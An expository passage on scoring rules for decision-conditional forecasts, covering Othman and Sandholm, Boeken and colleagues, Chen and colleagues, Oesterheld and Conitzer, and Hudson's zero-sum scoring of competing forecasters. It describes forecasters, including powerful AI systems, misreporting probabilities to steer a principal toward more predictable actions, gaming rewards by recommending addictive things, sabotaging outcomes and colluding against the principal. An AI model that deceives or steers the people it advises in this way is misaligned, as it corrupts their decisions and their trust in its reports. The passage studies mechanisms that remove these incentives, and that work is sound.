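The principal can be more than one decision-maker. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts a terrible traffic jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers take another road, where traffic is easier to predict, and the forecaster scores well there. Nobody learns how bad the traffic on the first road would have been.

Othman and Sandholm proved that when there is one forecaster and the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule ensures that a score-maximising forecaster will report honestly on the best action and let the principal take it. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels of the outcomes doesn't change the scores.

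For two outcomes, we can see why from G(q), the score that an honest forecaster expects when the probability is q. For the forecaster to be honest about the product that the company launches, G must be strictly convex. If the rule is symmetric, G has the same value at 0.25 as at 0.75. Strict convexity then makes G lower at 0.5, halfway between them, than at 0.25. The forecaster therefore expects a higher score when the company launches the worse product. For the forecaster always to prefer the better product, G would have to keep increasing as q goes from 0 to 1, and a symmetric curve can't do that.

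The company cannot solve the problem by also scoring the forecast for the product it did not launch, because it never observes that product's outcome. The payment for that forecast could not depend on whether it was true, so the adviser would report whichever number paid best. Boeken and colleagues generalise a result of Othman and Sandholm's to show that, when the principal takes the apparently best action, forecasts for other actions can affect a proper score only by changing which action she takes. The principal can therefore at most remove the forecaster's reason to lie about those other actions, without giving a positive reason to be honest.

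The company could give up the symmetry condition by paying the adviser more if the launch succeeds, but Hudson points out that an asymmetric rule requires the principal to decide how much she values every possible outcome. This is easy when a product can only succeed or fail. It is much harder when the principal asks a powerful AI system about policies with thousands of possible consequences, and an error in her valuation would give the system a reason to steer her towards the wrong policy. Paying by outcome, choosing some actions at random, and making forecasters compete can each restore honesty, but each has its own requirements.

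### Misreporting the action taken

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecast for product 2, which the company launches, is at least accurate. Its accuracy depends on how the company decides. Suppose the board favours product 1 and will launch product 2 only if the forecast is at least 40% for product 2 and at most 40% for product 1. The true probabilities are still 50% and 25%.

If the adviser is honest, the board launches product 1, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser reports 40% for both products, the board launches product 2, and the expected loss is only 0.21, even though both forecasts are false. That total includes 0.0225 because the forecast for product 2 is 15 percentage points too high. The best honest-looking strategy from before, reporting 20% and 25%, no longer works because 25% is below the board's minimum for product 2.

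Boeken and colleagues, who constructed these numbers, generalise the idea in their Theorem 2. Suppose one action's result is harder to predict than another's, and the principal takes the more predictable action only after hearing one particular false forecast for it. An honest forecaster then always has to predict the harder result. A dishonest one gets to predict the easier result, and gets a better expected score if the false forecast lowers that score by less than the greater predictability raises it. With true probabilities of 50% and 25%, this holds for any forecast for product 2 strictly between 0% and 50%.

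The theorem is that a standard scoring rule can't guarantee honest forecasts, even for the action taken, if a false forecast of an easier result can score better than an honest forecast of a harder one. Every strictly proper rule for two outcomes has this property. The expected score of an honest forecast is higher at some probabilities than at others, and a small enough error lowers the expected score by less than that difference. The failure occurs even when the forecast affects the event only through the action, so it is compatible with Theorem 1, since a correct conditional forecast exists but the forecaster can score better by reporting something else.

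A little randomness in the decision does not remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the board chooses the product by coin toss in a third of cases and follows its usual rule in the rest. The expected loss is then about 0.24 for the honest adviser and 0.22 for the one who reports 40% for both products.

Theorem 2 covers every possible way of choosing an action, including ones that nobody would adopt. A principal who takes the action with the highest forecast usually gives the forecaster no reason to misreport its forecast for that action, since the forecaster can lower the other forecasts instead. But the board's rule is plausible, because organisations often have a preferred option and a minimum standard for the alternative. A forecaster who knows the standard can adjust the forecast to meet it.

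### Mistakes that nobody corrects

These examples all assume a forecaster that maximises its expected score. As with single forecasts, a developer can avoid rewarding the lies by training with gradient descent that treats the outcome, and here also the action, as fixed. After each launch, training only moves the forecast for the launched product towards what happened.

This doesn't make the forecaster accurate about the other product. Suppose it starts with forecasts of 20% for product 1 and 30% for product 2. The company keeps launching product 2, and training gradually lowers that forecast to the correct 25%. The company never launches product 1, so that forecast stays at 20%, although the true chance of success is 50%. Training does correct an overestimate that leads the company to launch the worse product. If the forecaster starts at 50% for product 1 and 60% for product 2, the company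 launches product 2 until the forecast for it falls below 50%, and then switches to product 1.

Retraining works much better if the company sometimes launches each product regardless of the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining then produces the correct conditional forecast, given enough data and a model flexible enough to fit it, and that further rounds leave the forecast unchanged. In the bank-run example, retraining a single unconditional forecast took several rounds and could settle at 90%. This result still assumes that the forecast affects the event only through the action, and a company may be reluctant to launch a product that it expects to fail.

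## Paying the adviser by outcome, random choice or repeated trials

Occasionally launching products at random helps retraining. It can also remove a score-maximising adviser's reason to lie, but only if the company changes how it pays the adviser.

In the two-product example, product 1 would succeed with probability 0.5 and product 2 with probability 0.25, and the adviser gains by understating product 1's probability as 0.2. Suppose the company launches the product with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. Under the ordinary Brier rule, an honest adviser has an expected loss of 0.249 and a dishonest one has an expected loss of 0.189, because a 1% chance of a bad score on product 1 is too small to offset the gain from lying.

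### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposes dividing the adviser's score by the probability the company gave to the action it took. This compensates for the small chance of launching the less favoured product. If the company launches the favoured product, it divides the score by 0.99, which changes little, but if it launches the other one, it divides by 0.01, which makes the score a hundred times larger.

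Let R(a) be the probability that the company takes action a, and S(pₐ, qₐ) the expected score of the adviser's forecast for that action. Adding up over the actions, the adviser expects

Σ R(a) × S(pₐ, qₐ) / R(a) = Σ S(pₐ, qₐ).

The probabilities cancel, so the expected score is the same as if the company had launched both products and scored both forecasts in full. The adviser can still change which product the company launches, but this no longer affects the expected score. Honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Falsely reporting 0.2 for product 1 now raises the expected loss by 0.09, to 0.5275.

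The fuller account, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), compares the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. If the assistant divides each grade by the probability of picking that question, students get the same expected total as if the assistant had graded every question.

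The method also helps when the company pays only for improvements on an existing forecast. Chen and colleagues describe a market whose current forecast gives solar energy a 2/3 chance of turning a profit and wind energy a 2/5 chance. The last trader thinks solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees about wind. If she reports this honestly, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she believes is worse, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. She expects that correction to reduce the Brier loss by about 0.11. If the company instead chooses at random and divides her score by the probability of the investment it chose, she expects to gain 0.11 from correcting the solar forecast whichever investment the company favours, and lying about wind lowers her expected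 score by 0.16.

Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have some chance of being taken, since the adviser has no reason to be accurate about an action that the company never takes. (With a single adviser there can be isolated exceptions, which they think are unlikely to be useful.) The company can still favour the better product as heavily as it likes, and can choose the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as none is zero and it uses the same probabilities for scoring.

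The next table shows the effect of favouring the better product more heavily. The last column gives how many honest and how many dishonest forecasts the company would need before the difference of 0.09 in average loss was likely to be twice its standard error.

| Chance of launching the less favoured product | Multiplier on its score | Company's chance of success | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
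| 50% | 2 | 37.5% | 200 |
| 10% | 10 | 47.5% | 1,300 |
| 1% | 100 | 49.75% | 14,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 49.975% | 140,000 |

The adviser's payments become more erratic as the company takes fewer risks. Suppose each unit of Brier loss costs the adviser $1,000 and the less favoured product has a 1% chance of being launched. An honest adviser usually pays about $250, but if the company launches product 2 and it succeeds, the adviser owes $56,250. Few people would sign a contract with that risk. For an AI system, the problem is the last column, because, as Hudson points out, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

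*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses such scores for machine learning, in problems where a learner sees only the result of the action taken. It extends the formula to deterministic choices by giving a score of zero to any action with zero probability. With one adviser, however, if the favourite is always launched, the score is divided by a probability of 1. This leaves the ordinary score, and the adviser again has an incentive to steer the choice.

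### Committing to bad actions

The company must also be willing to launch a product that it expects to fail. Chen and colleagues call this commitment "possibly noncredible". Suppose the company announces a 1% chance for the less favoured product, but when that product is drawn, it launches the favourite instead nine times out of ten. If it still divides by 0.99 and 0.01, an honest adviser has an expected loss of 0.271 and a dishonest one 0.223. An adviser who expects the company to back out will therefore lie.

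Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions, or that they always know their exact probability of taking each one. Estimating the probabilities from past decisions may not solve this. Boeken and colleagues say the estimate would have to be unbiased, and that it is unclear whether an unbiased one exists.

For some decisions, even a tiny chance of picking a disastrous policy at random is too much. If a policy would kill a million people, a one-in-a-million chance of adopting it kills one person on average each time a government uses the method. The government could leave such policies off the list and randomise among the rest, but it may be asking the adviser because it doesn't know which policies are disastrous.

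### Giving the adviser a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020), the principal always follows the adviser's recommendation. The adviser receives a share of the principal's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the principal.

If a success is worth $1 million to the company and the adviser's share is 1%, the adviser expects $5,000 from a launch of product 1 and $2,500 from a launch of product 2. The best choice for the company is also the best for the adviser, who therefore recommends product 1.

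This payment gives the adviser no reason to report the right probabilities. Forecasts of 90% and 10% lead to the same launch as forecasts of 50% and 25% and earn the same $5,000. A company that needs to know how likely success is, perhaps to decide how many units to make, would learn only which product to launch.

Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by selling shares at rising prices. Suppose one share pays $1 if the launch succeeds. The company sells the adviser small pieces of it, and the price per share rises steadily from $0 to $1 as the adviser buys. If the company launches product 1, the adviser buys until the price reaches 50 cents, which is what a share is worth. The adviser has then paid 12.5 cents for half a share worth 25 cents on average, so the expected profit is 12.5 cents. With product 2, the adviser stops at a price of 25 cents and expects a profit of only about 3 cents. The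 adviser therefore recommends product 1, and the price at which the adviser stops buying equals the honest probability of success.

In general, the expected profit is q²/2, half of what an honest forecaster expects under the Brier rule with a bonus of 1 for success. The bonus makes the adviser prefer the product that is more likely to succeed, just as it determined which self-consistent forecast the newspaper would publish in the earlier bank example.

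Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with more than two possible outcomes, the company can give the adviser a strict incentive to report the expected utility of the recommended action, but not the rest of the forecast for it. Suppose one launch is certain to earn $1 million, while another has an even chance of earning $2 million or nothing. If an honest adviser expected a higher payment from the safe launch, they would still recommend it after a very small improvement had made the risky launch better. The two expected payments must therefore be equal, as must those for any other launch with the same average earnings. This makes G, the honest adviser's expected score, flat across all these forecasts, which strict properness does not allow. An adviser who reports the right average can therefore misstate the risk without lowering their expected payment.

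Chen and colleagues also show that paying for recommendations can work only if the principal never prefers a lottery between two options to both of those options. Anyone who maximises expected value meets this condition, but it fails for a hospital that would rather toss a coin between two patients than choose either of them.

### Adding a small score for accuracy

Theorem 4 of Boeken and colleagues recovers the full forecast for the recommended action under an extra assumption. They measure utility from 0 to 1 and assume that the principal knows some number Δ smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. She pays the adviser the utility of the outcome plus Δ times a strictly proper score, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The score term can vary by at most Δ, so a more predictable outcome cannot make up for a worse action. When the adviser recommends the best action,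 only an accurate forecast for it earns the highest expected payment.

For the two products the difference is 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. If the proper score is 1 minus the Brier loss, an adviser who forecasts honestly earns, on average, 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. An adviser who steers the company to product 2 earns 0.41, and one who exaggerates product 1's chances to 60% earns 0.648.

The assumption matters more when there are three outcomes. Suppose a cautious launch always brings a modest profit, with a utility of 0.5, while a bold launch has a 55% chance of a large profit, with a utility of 1, and otherwise brings nothing. The bold launch has the higher expected utility, by 0.05. If the company sets Δ to 0.3 and uses the three-outcome Brier loss, halved to fit the scale, the adviser expects a payment of 0.80 from the cautious launch and 0.78 from the bold one, and so recommends the cautious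 one. With Δ at 0.04, the expected payments are 0.54 and 0.58, and the adviser recommends the bold launch. But the incentive to be accurate is then weak, because moving ten percentage points from one outcome to another in the forecast lowers the adviser's expected payment by only 0.0004.

Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might reasonably assume such a gap for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. If two actions could be almost equally good, no fixed Δ would be small enough, so their theorem does not contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's result.

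### Deciding what counts as a good result

A company can use profit as a rough measure of utility, but many principals have no such measure. A principal could wait until she sees the outcome and then decide how much it was worth, so she doesn't have to value thousands of possibilities that never happen. But her judgement then determines the payment, and Hudson warns that the method can fail when an outcome changes what she wants or her ability to report it honestly. For example, an AI system rewarded according to its users' satisfaction could increase its reward by recommending something addictive.

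The principal can gain some protection by keeping her utility function secret. She could ask for a full forecast for every action, choose an action herself, and pay the adviser according to the utility she obtains. An adviser who didn't know what she wanted could not tell which false forecasts were harmless, so he would have good reason to describe every action honestly. But a capable AI system could probably guess much of what its user wants.

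Payment by outcome also gives an AI system a stake in what happens in the world, which the oracle design was meant to avoid.

A principal may also pay for advice that makes no difference. If the company would have launched product 1 anyway, the adviser's expected payment is still $5,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that with several advisers, strictly proper schemes generally pay even those whose information turns out to have no value.

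Some decisions are easier because the event that matters doesn't depend on them. A farmer deciding whether to harvest early will see whether it rains whatever she decides, so she can score the forecast as usual. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that she can also score a recommendation by how well it would have turned out, even if she didn't follow it. The adviser might still want her to choose a particular action, perhaps because the adviser rents out harvesting machines. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with this case by compensating the adviser for decisions that go against the adviser's interests, so the farmer has to know something about those interests.

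### Charging only for the error

An adviser steers a principal in order to reduce q(1 − q), the part of the Brier loss that comes from unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of this part, so that only the error, (p − q)², counts against the adviser. Their Theorem 5 shows that the error is lowest when the forecasts are correct for every action the principal might take after hearing them. An estimate of the error gives the same incentive if it is right on average.

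The company can't make such an estimate from a single launch. Whatever amounts it subtracts after a success and after a failure, their average is a straight line when plotted against q, while q(1 − q) is a curve. Two independent launches are enough. Suppose the company launches the product in two similar towns, and let y₁ and y₂ be the outcomes, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The ordinary Brier loss squares one gap between forecast and outcome. The company can instead multiply the two gaps:

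(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Because the launches are independent, the average of this product is (p − q)(p − q), which is exactly the error.

An honest adviser's expected loss is therefore zero at every probability. No strictly proper rule based on a single outcome can keep an honest adviser's expected loss constant across probabilities.

Lemma 1 of Boeken and colleagues gives a formula for any number of trials. If a fraction r of n launches succeed, the estimated error is

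(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed success rate. On average it overstates the error because the observed rate varies by chance, and the second term corrects for this. If 7 of 10 launches succeed after a forecast of 0.8, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.21/9, or about −0.013.

The estimate can be negative, even though a true squared error can't, because it only has to be right on average. If the adviser correctly forecasts a probability of 0.8, the true error is zero, and estimates below zero balance those above it, such as the 0.04 that the adviser pays when all ten launches succeed. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would again give the adviser a reason to steer the company's choice. With two launches, an honest adviser would lose 0.125 on average if the company launched product 1 but only 0.07 if it launched product 2.

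Without rounding, the adviser gains nothing by lowering the forecast for product 1 to 0.2. But the adviser also loses nothing by this lie if the company then launches only product 2, because the forecast for product 2 is correct. The company could launch the favoured product in eight towns and the other one in two, which would give the lie an expected loss of 0.018 without the need to choose the towns at random or multiply any score by a hundred. Alternatively, it could add a small share of the profit to the adviser's pay. Since honest forecasts have an expected loss of zero for either product, the share alone would decide which one the adviser recommended, and the company would not need to know the gap that Theorem 4 requires.

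### One-off events and self-consistent forecasts

The method needs at least two trials of any action the principal takes, so it doesn't work for a presidential election or a decision to go to war. Treating similar events as repeated trials is risky because their outcomes may be correlated. If panic always spreads, for example, either all of a country's banks suffer runs or none do. Then y₁ and y₂ are always equal, and the product of the two gaps is the ordinary Brier loss.

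The estimate also fails if the trials have different probabilities. If a product would succeed with probability 0.9 in one town and 0.5 in another, a forecast of 0.7 for both has an average estimated error of −0.04. An adviser would gain from a forecast that made the two towns' probabilities differ more.

The method also works for forecasts that directly influence an event, if suitable trials are available. With enough similar appeals, it would penalise the earlier charity website only for the error in its forecast. Exaggerating the forecast from 0.7 to 0.8 would then raise the website's expected loss from zero to 0.0056.

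In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected loss of zero if the banks are similar and independent. A forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.003. The forecaster therefore no longer has a reason to announce that a run is certain, or to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. But it also has no reason to avoid 90%, and a very small side payment could determine which forecast it gives.

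### Advisers who can act on the outcome

An adviser who works for the company may be able to help or sabotage a launch after making the forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage, and that one on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism. They study "principal-aligned" payment rules, which don't reward forecasters for doing things the principal would not want.

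When a launch can only succeed or fail, the adviser must never receive more for a failure than for a success. The table shows what happens if the company launches product 2 after an honest forecast of 25%.

| Payment rule | Adviser's score if product 2 succeeds | Adviser's score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss, counted as a negative score | −0.56 | −0.06 |
| The same, divided by a launch probability of 1% | −56.25 | −6.25 |
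| Brier loss with a bonus of 1 for success | 0.44 | −0.06 |

Under the ordinary Brier rule, the adviser scores 0.5 higher if the product fails, which creates an incentive to sabotage it. Dividing by the launch probability makes this incentive a hundred times stronger. The bonus reverses it, because an adviser who forecasts p then scores 2p higher if the launch succeeds than if it fails. If the company combines the two methods, it should add the bonus before dividing.

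Selling the adviser shares at rising prices has the same effect as the bonus, because the adviser can profit only from success. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a company with several advisers must not let any of them sell its shares short, because an adviser who did so could profit from a failure.

This protection is expensive when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned method can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as a method without this property. In an ordinary market, traders who bet on failure help to pay those who bet on success. If nobody may gain from a failure, the company itself has to pay for everyone's stake in success.

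An adviser who can act between repeated trials may have a reason to sabotage a later one. Suppose the forecast is 25% and the launch in the first town succeeds. Under the two-town formula, the adviser then loses 0.56 if the second launch also succeeds but gains 0.19 if it fails. The company can prevent sabotage by launching in both towns at once and keeping the first results from the adviser.

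## Two forecasters scored against each other

The remedies in the previous section require the principal to put a value on outcomes, take some bad actions at random, or try the same action more than once. Hudson proposes a mechanism that instead requires a second forecaster who knows as much as the first.

Each forecaster tells the company how likely each product is to succeed if the company launches it. The company launches one product, and each forecaster then receives its proper score for that product minus the average score of its rivals. Suppose there are two forecasters, A and B, who gave the launched product probabilities a and b. If its true probability of success is q, A's expected payment is

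S(a, q) − S(b, q),

and B's is the same amount with the opposite sign. Hudson calls this zero-sum scoring because the payments always add up to zero.

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* had already proposed this formula, which centres each forecaster's payment on the average payment to the others, for uses such as betting among several people and surveys with a fixed budget. Hudson applies it to forecasts that determine what the principal does.

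To keep forecasts honest, the payment has to be the difference between the two forecasters' scores, not a prize for the better score. According to *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose A and B both believe the chance of rain is 70%, and B reports 70%. If A reports 71%, A has the lower Brier loss whenever it rains, and so expects to win the prize 70% of the time. Under zero-sum scoring, which pays A the difference in scores, the same exaggeration lowers A's expected payment by 0.0001.

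### Why predictability stops paying

A forecaster's expected score is G(q), the score an honest forecaster would expect, minus the error in its forecast. A and B are forecasting the same launch, so G(q) is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Under the Brier rule, A's expected payment is

(b − q)² − (a − q)²,

which is B's error minus A's error. If A persuades the company to launch a more predictable product, both scores rise by the same amount and A's payment does not change. Neither forecaster gains by making the outcome less predictable either.

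In the previous section, the company had to launch a product twice to separate the error in a forecast from the unpredictability of the outcome. With zero-sum scoring, one launch is enough, because B's score shows how hard the outcome was to predict. If B is honest, A's expected score for an honest forecast is zero, whichever product the company launches.

A fixed reference forecast could not replace B. In the earlier solar and wind example, a trader paid for improving on the market's forecasts wanted the company to choose the investment that the market had misjudged. If B knows the true probabilities and reports them, A has no such misjudgment to exploit.

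### Believing the more favourable forecast

If A and B disagree, the company must decide whom to believe. Under the optimistic decision rule, it judges each product by the most favourable forecast that anyone gave for it, and launches the product that then looks best. If three forecasters give a product chances of 20%, 30% and 60%, the company treats its chance as 60%. (The version of Hudson's paper published in 2025 calls this property "independence from suboptimal alternatives".)

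In the earlier two-product example, the true probabilities of success were 50% and 25%, and a single adviser gained by reporting only 20% for product 1. The table shows A's results when B is honest about both products.

| A's forecasts for products 1 and 2 | Product launched | A's expected payment, logarithmic rule | A's expected payment, Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
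| 20% and 25% | 1 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| 50% and 60% | 2 | −0.25 | −0.12 |

In the second row, the company believes B's 50% and launches product 1 anyway. The launch tests A's false forecast, which lowers A's score by 0.22 under the logarithmic rule. A can still get product 2 launched by exaggerating its chances, as in the third row, but the launch tests that forecast too.

If the company believed the less favourable forecast instead, A's report of 20% would be enough to stop the launch of product 1. A would lose nothing, because its forecast for product 2 is accurate, and B could not get product 1 launched by telling the truth about it. When the company believes the more favourable forecast, either forecaster can get a product tested that the other has unfairly dismissed.

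Hudson's own example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the report with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't help with only one forecaster. Deaths are easier to predict at 90% than at 20%, so the forecaster does best to claim that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. But if a rival reports the true 20% risk with extra care, the patients get that care under the optimistic rule, and a forecaster who claimed 95% has an expected Brier payment of −0.56.

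### Why every equilibrium leads to the best action

These examples assume that B is honest, but B might lie too. Hudson therefore considers every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports from which no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. His Theorem 2 applies when two or more forecasters are scored by a zero-sum rule and the principal uses the optimistic decision rule. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and every forecast for that action is correct.

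Honest reporting is an equilibrium because it gives a forecaster an expected score of zero, and no report can do better when the forecaster's rivals make no errors. The rest of the proof rules out equilibria in which the principal takes an action other than the best one or receives a false forecast for the best action.

First, every forecaster's expected payment is exactly zero in any equilibrium (Lemma 1). A forecaster who reports the truth about every action has no error whatever the principal does, and its rivals' errors can't be negative, so its expected payment is at least zero. Every forecaster can report this way, so none expects less than zero in equilibrium. Since the payments add up to zero, none can expect more either.

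Next, suppose that someone's forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. For example, A might report 60% for product 2. The company then launches product 2, or another product that someone has overrated even more. The winning forecast is wrong, and any other forecaster can report the truth about the launched product without changing the launch, since the company still believes the most favourable forecast. If B reports 25% for product 2, B's expected score is 0.12 under the Brier rule. But everyone's expected score is zero in equilibrium, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

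Suppose that one forecaster makes the best action look worse than it is, for example by reporting 20% for product 1. A rival can report the true 50%. The previous step showed that no product looks better than this, so the company launches product 1. If there are only two forecasters, the rival then earns at least 0.09 from the other's error, so this kind of misreport can't happen in equilibrium either.

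The forecasts for the best action are therefore neither too favourable nor too unfavourable. Hudson also assumes that the principal can break every tie, so that she is never indifferent between two different forecasts, and under this assumption the forecasts must be exactly right.

Each step of the proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster must know them for every action the principal might take to guarantee itself a score of zero, and it must know them to gain from correcting a rival. If B knew nothing and reported 50% for everything, the size of B's errors would depend on the product, so A would again care which one the company launched.

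### Forecasts for actions not taken

If the company launches product 1, it never tests the forecasts for product 2. The forecasters get the same score whether they report honestly about product 2 or lie slightly, so the theorem does not guarantee that these forecasts are correct.

Scoring the two forecasters against each other does limit how wrong their forecasts for untaken actions can be. If A's forecast for product 2 is bad enough, B can exaggerate product 2's chances just enough to get it launched and still have a smaller error than A. Under the Brier rule, the forecast for an untaken action can differ from its true probability by no more than that probability differs from the best action's. If product 2's true probability is 45% and product 1's is 50%, forecasts for product 2 must lie between 40% and 50%. If product 2's is 25%, any forecast from 0% to 50% is possible. The logarithmic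 rule penalizes very low forecasts more, which raises the lower limit in the 25% case from 0% to about 8%.

The limit is therefore tight for close competitors and loose for poor ones. That suits a company choosing which product to launch, but not one that wants to know how badly a rejected product would have done.

In Theorem 5, Hudson gets honest forecasts for every action by using a different decision rule. The principal takes an action that the forecasters disagree about or, if they agree on everything, the action that looks best. Any lie can then lead to a test, so the only equilibrium is complete honesty, and the principal takes the best action because nobody disagrees. Hudson acknowledges that this rule is fragile. If A reports 25% for product 2 and B reports 25.1%, the company launches product 2, even though both report 50% for product 1. Real forecasters would almost always disagree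 by that much about something.

### Averaging the forecasts

The optimistic rule can be hard to follow. If one forecaster gives a product a 60% chance and the other gives it 10%, the company has to ignore the 10% forecast. Hudson doubts that a principal would always be willing to discard half the information, so he also considers an averaging rule, under which the principal takes the action with the best average forecast.

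This works with two forecasters if the principal's preferences satisfy the independence axiom (Theorem 3). Under the axiom, if she prefers one forecast to another, she still prefers it after mixing each with any third forecast in the same proportion. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom. The hospital that would rather toss a coin between two patients than choose either violates it, but could still use the optimistic rule.

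In the two-product example, a report of 20% from A and 50% from B gives product 1 an average of 35%. The company launches it, and A loses 0.22 under the logarithmic rule, as before. But A can now change which product the company launches while losing very little. If A reports 0% for product 1 and 26% for product 2, the averages are 25% and 25.5%, so the company launches product 2. A loses only 0.0001 under the Brier rule for its error on that product. A's score gives it no reason to do this, but a forecaster with a small outside interest in product 2 would. Under the optimistic rule, a forecaster who gets product 2 launched against an honest rival loses at least 0.0625.

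B can respond by reporting 50% for product 1 and 0% for product 2. The averages become 25% and 13%, the company launches product 1, and B earns 0.25 from A's error. B loses nothing by misreporting product 2, because the company does not test that forecast. The proof depends on one forecaster being able to outweigh the other in this way.

With three forecasters, one may not be able to outweigh the other two. Suppose the true probabilities are 70% for product 1 and 60% for product 2, and all three report 0% and 60%. If one of them switches to the most extreme reports in favor of product 1, 100% and 0%, the averages become 33% and 40%. The company still launches product 2, so the false reports are an equilibrium.

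Two of the forecasters could break this equilibrium by changing their reports together. If both report 70% for product 1 and 0% for product 2, the averages are 47% and 20%, and each gains about 0.25 from the third one's error. Theorem 4 restores the result for any number of forecasters by considering only strong equilibria, in which no group can gain by changing its reports together. This relies on forecasters cooperating against a liar, and a principal who encourages that may also make it easier for them to cooperate against her. Using only two forecasters avoids this problem. The principal can also avoid it by picking one forecaster at random and taking the action that forecaster rates best, which Hudson's Theorem 10 shows is enough for any number of forecasters.

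### Why the scores must cancel

Adding a second forecaster is not enough to keep the first honest if each is scored separately. Suppose product 1 would succeed with probability 30% and product 2 with probability 28%. The company uses the optimistic rule and pays each forecaster according to the ordinary Brier rule. If A and B are both honest, each has an expected loss of 0.21. If B stays honest but A reports 31% for product 2, the company launches product 2, and A's expected loss falls to 0.2025. The exaggeration adds 0.0009 to A's expected loss, but switching to the more predictable product reduces it by 0.0084. With zero-sum scoring, A would expect to lose 0.0009 by exaggerating.

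Hudson proves in Theorem 6 of the 2024 preprint that, among symmetric scoring rules, which treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can provide the guarantee in Theorem 2. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* adds the condition that honesty must be strictly best for whichever action the principal takes. Without this condition, a rule that isn't zero-sum could also work, because one could change the payments for reports that never occur in equilibrium.

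Hudson infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build in zero-sum scoring deliberately. The inference is reasonable for systems that choose reports to maximise a score. It applies less to a system trained with the action and outcome held fixed, which has no incentive to steer the principal.

The theorem also allows simpler uses of two forecasters. The company could pay one adviser a share of the profit for recommending a product, and pay another under the ordinary Brier rule for forecasting how the recommended product will do. The second adviser can't influence the choice, because the company has already committed to a product, and the two advisers don't need to know the same things. But the company must then put a value on the result, whereas with zero-sum scoring it only has to say which forecast it prefers. That helps if it can't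 put its values into numbers, though comparing two forecasts that each cover thousands of possible outcomes may be no easier than judging the single outcome that occurs.

### Searching through many actions

A principal who describes her actions in enough detail to prevent influence may have a very long list of them. Hudson's Theorem 7 shows that the number of comparisons she needs to find the best one grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. For example, a launch plan with ten yes-or-no details has 1,024 versions, and she can find the best with ten comparisons.

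The company first divides the plans into two groups of 512, perhaps those with free delivery and those without. It asks both forecasters what will happen if it continues the search within each group. It keeps the group with the better forecast and repeats the process until one plan remains.

Reasoning backwards from the last round shows why the forecasters stay honest. In that round only two plans remain, and by Theorem 2 the company chooses the better one. In the round before, the correct forecast for a pair of plans is therefore the forecast for the better plan in it. By the same reasoning, the correct forecast for any group is the forecast for its best plan, so every round is effectively a choice between two plans and Theorem 2 applies. The forecasters must not receive any fixed fee on top of their zero-sum scores. If they earned a fee in each round, for instance, they might prefer whichever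 group led to more rounds.

Theorem 8 reduces the search to a single comparison. The principal first asks a forecaster which plan she will choose, and scores the answer with an ordinary proper rule. She then compares that plan with all the others as a group. The ordinary rule is safe for the first question because the search ends at the best plan whatever the forecaster answers.

Both methods reduce the principal's work but not the forecasters'. To forecast what will happen if the company keeps the group with free delivery, a forecaster must know which of the group's 512 plans the company would choose. A very capable AI system might be able to work this out, but a human consultant would have to evaluate most of the plans anyway.

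### Randomising among acceptable actions

Sometimes the principal needs accurate forecasts for actions she will probably not take. Hudson has in mind developers who train an AI system to act in the world. The system proposes several actions, but the developers can carry out only one and have to judge the others by their predicted results. If those predictions are wrong, the developers give the system incorrect feedback.

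Taking some actions at random would test more of the forecasts. Chen and colleagues showed that, with a single forecaster, every action must have some chance of being taken, even disastrous ones. Theorem 12 shows that, with zero-sum scoring and an optimistic rule, the principal can randomise among only the actions she finds acceptable. In every equilibrium, she gets correct forecasts for every action she might take, and she takes each action with the same probability as she would if she knew the true probabilities.

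Suppose the company adds a product 3 with a 5% chance of success. It launches each product other than the favourite with probability 1% if that product's forecast chance of success is at least 20%, and never otherwise. With honest forecasts, product 2 has a 1% chance of being launched and product 3 has none. The forecasters can't exclude product 2 by both forecasting 10% for it, because either could report the true 25%, which would restore the 1% chance of launch and give the honest forecaster a positive expected payment. If both forecast 30% for product 3, either could gain by correcting that too.

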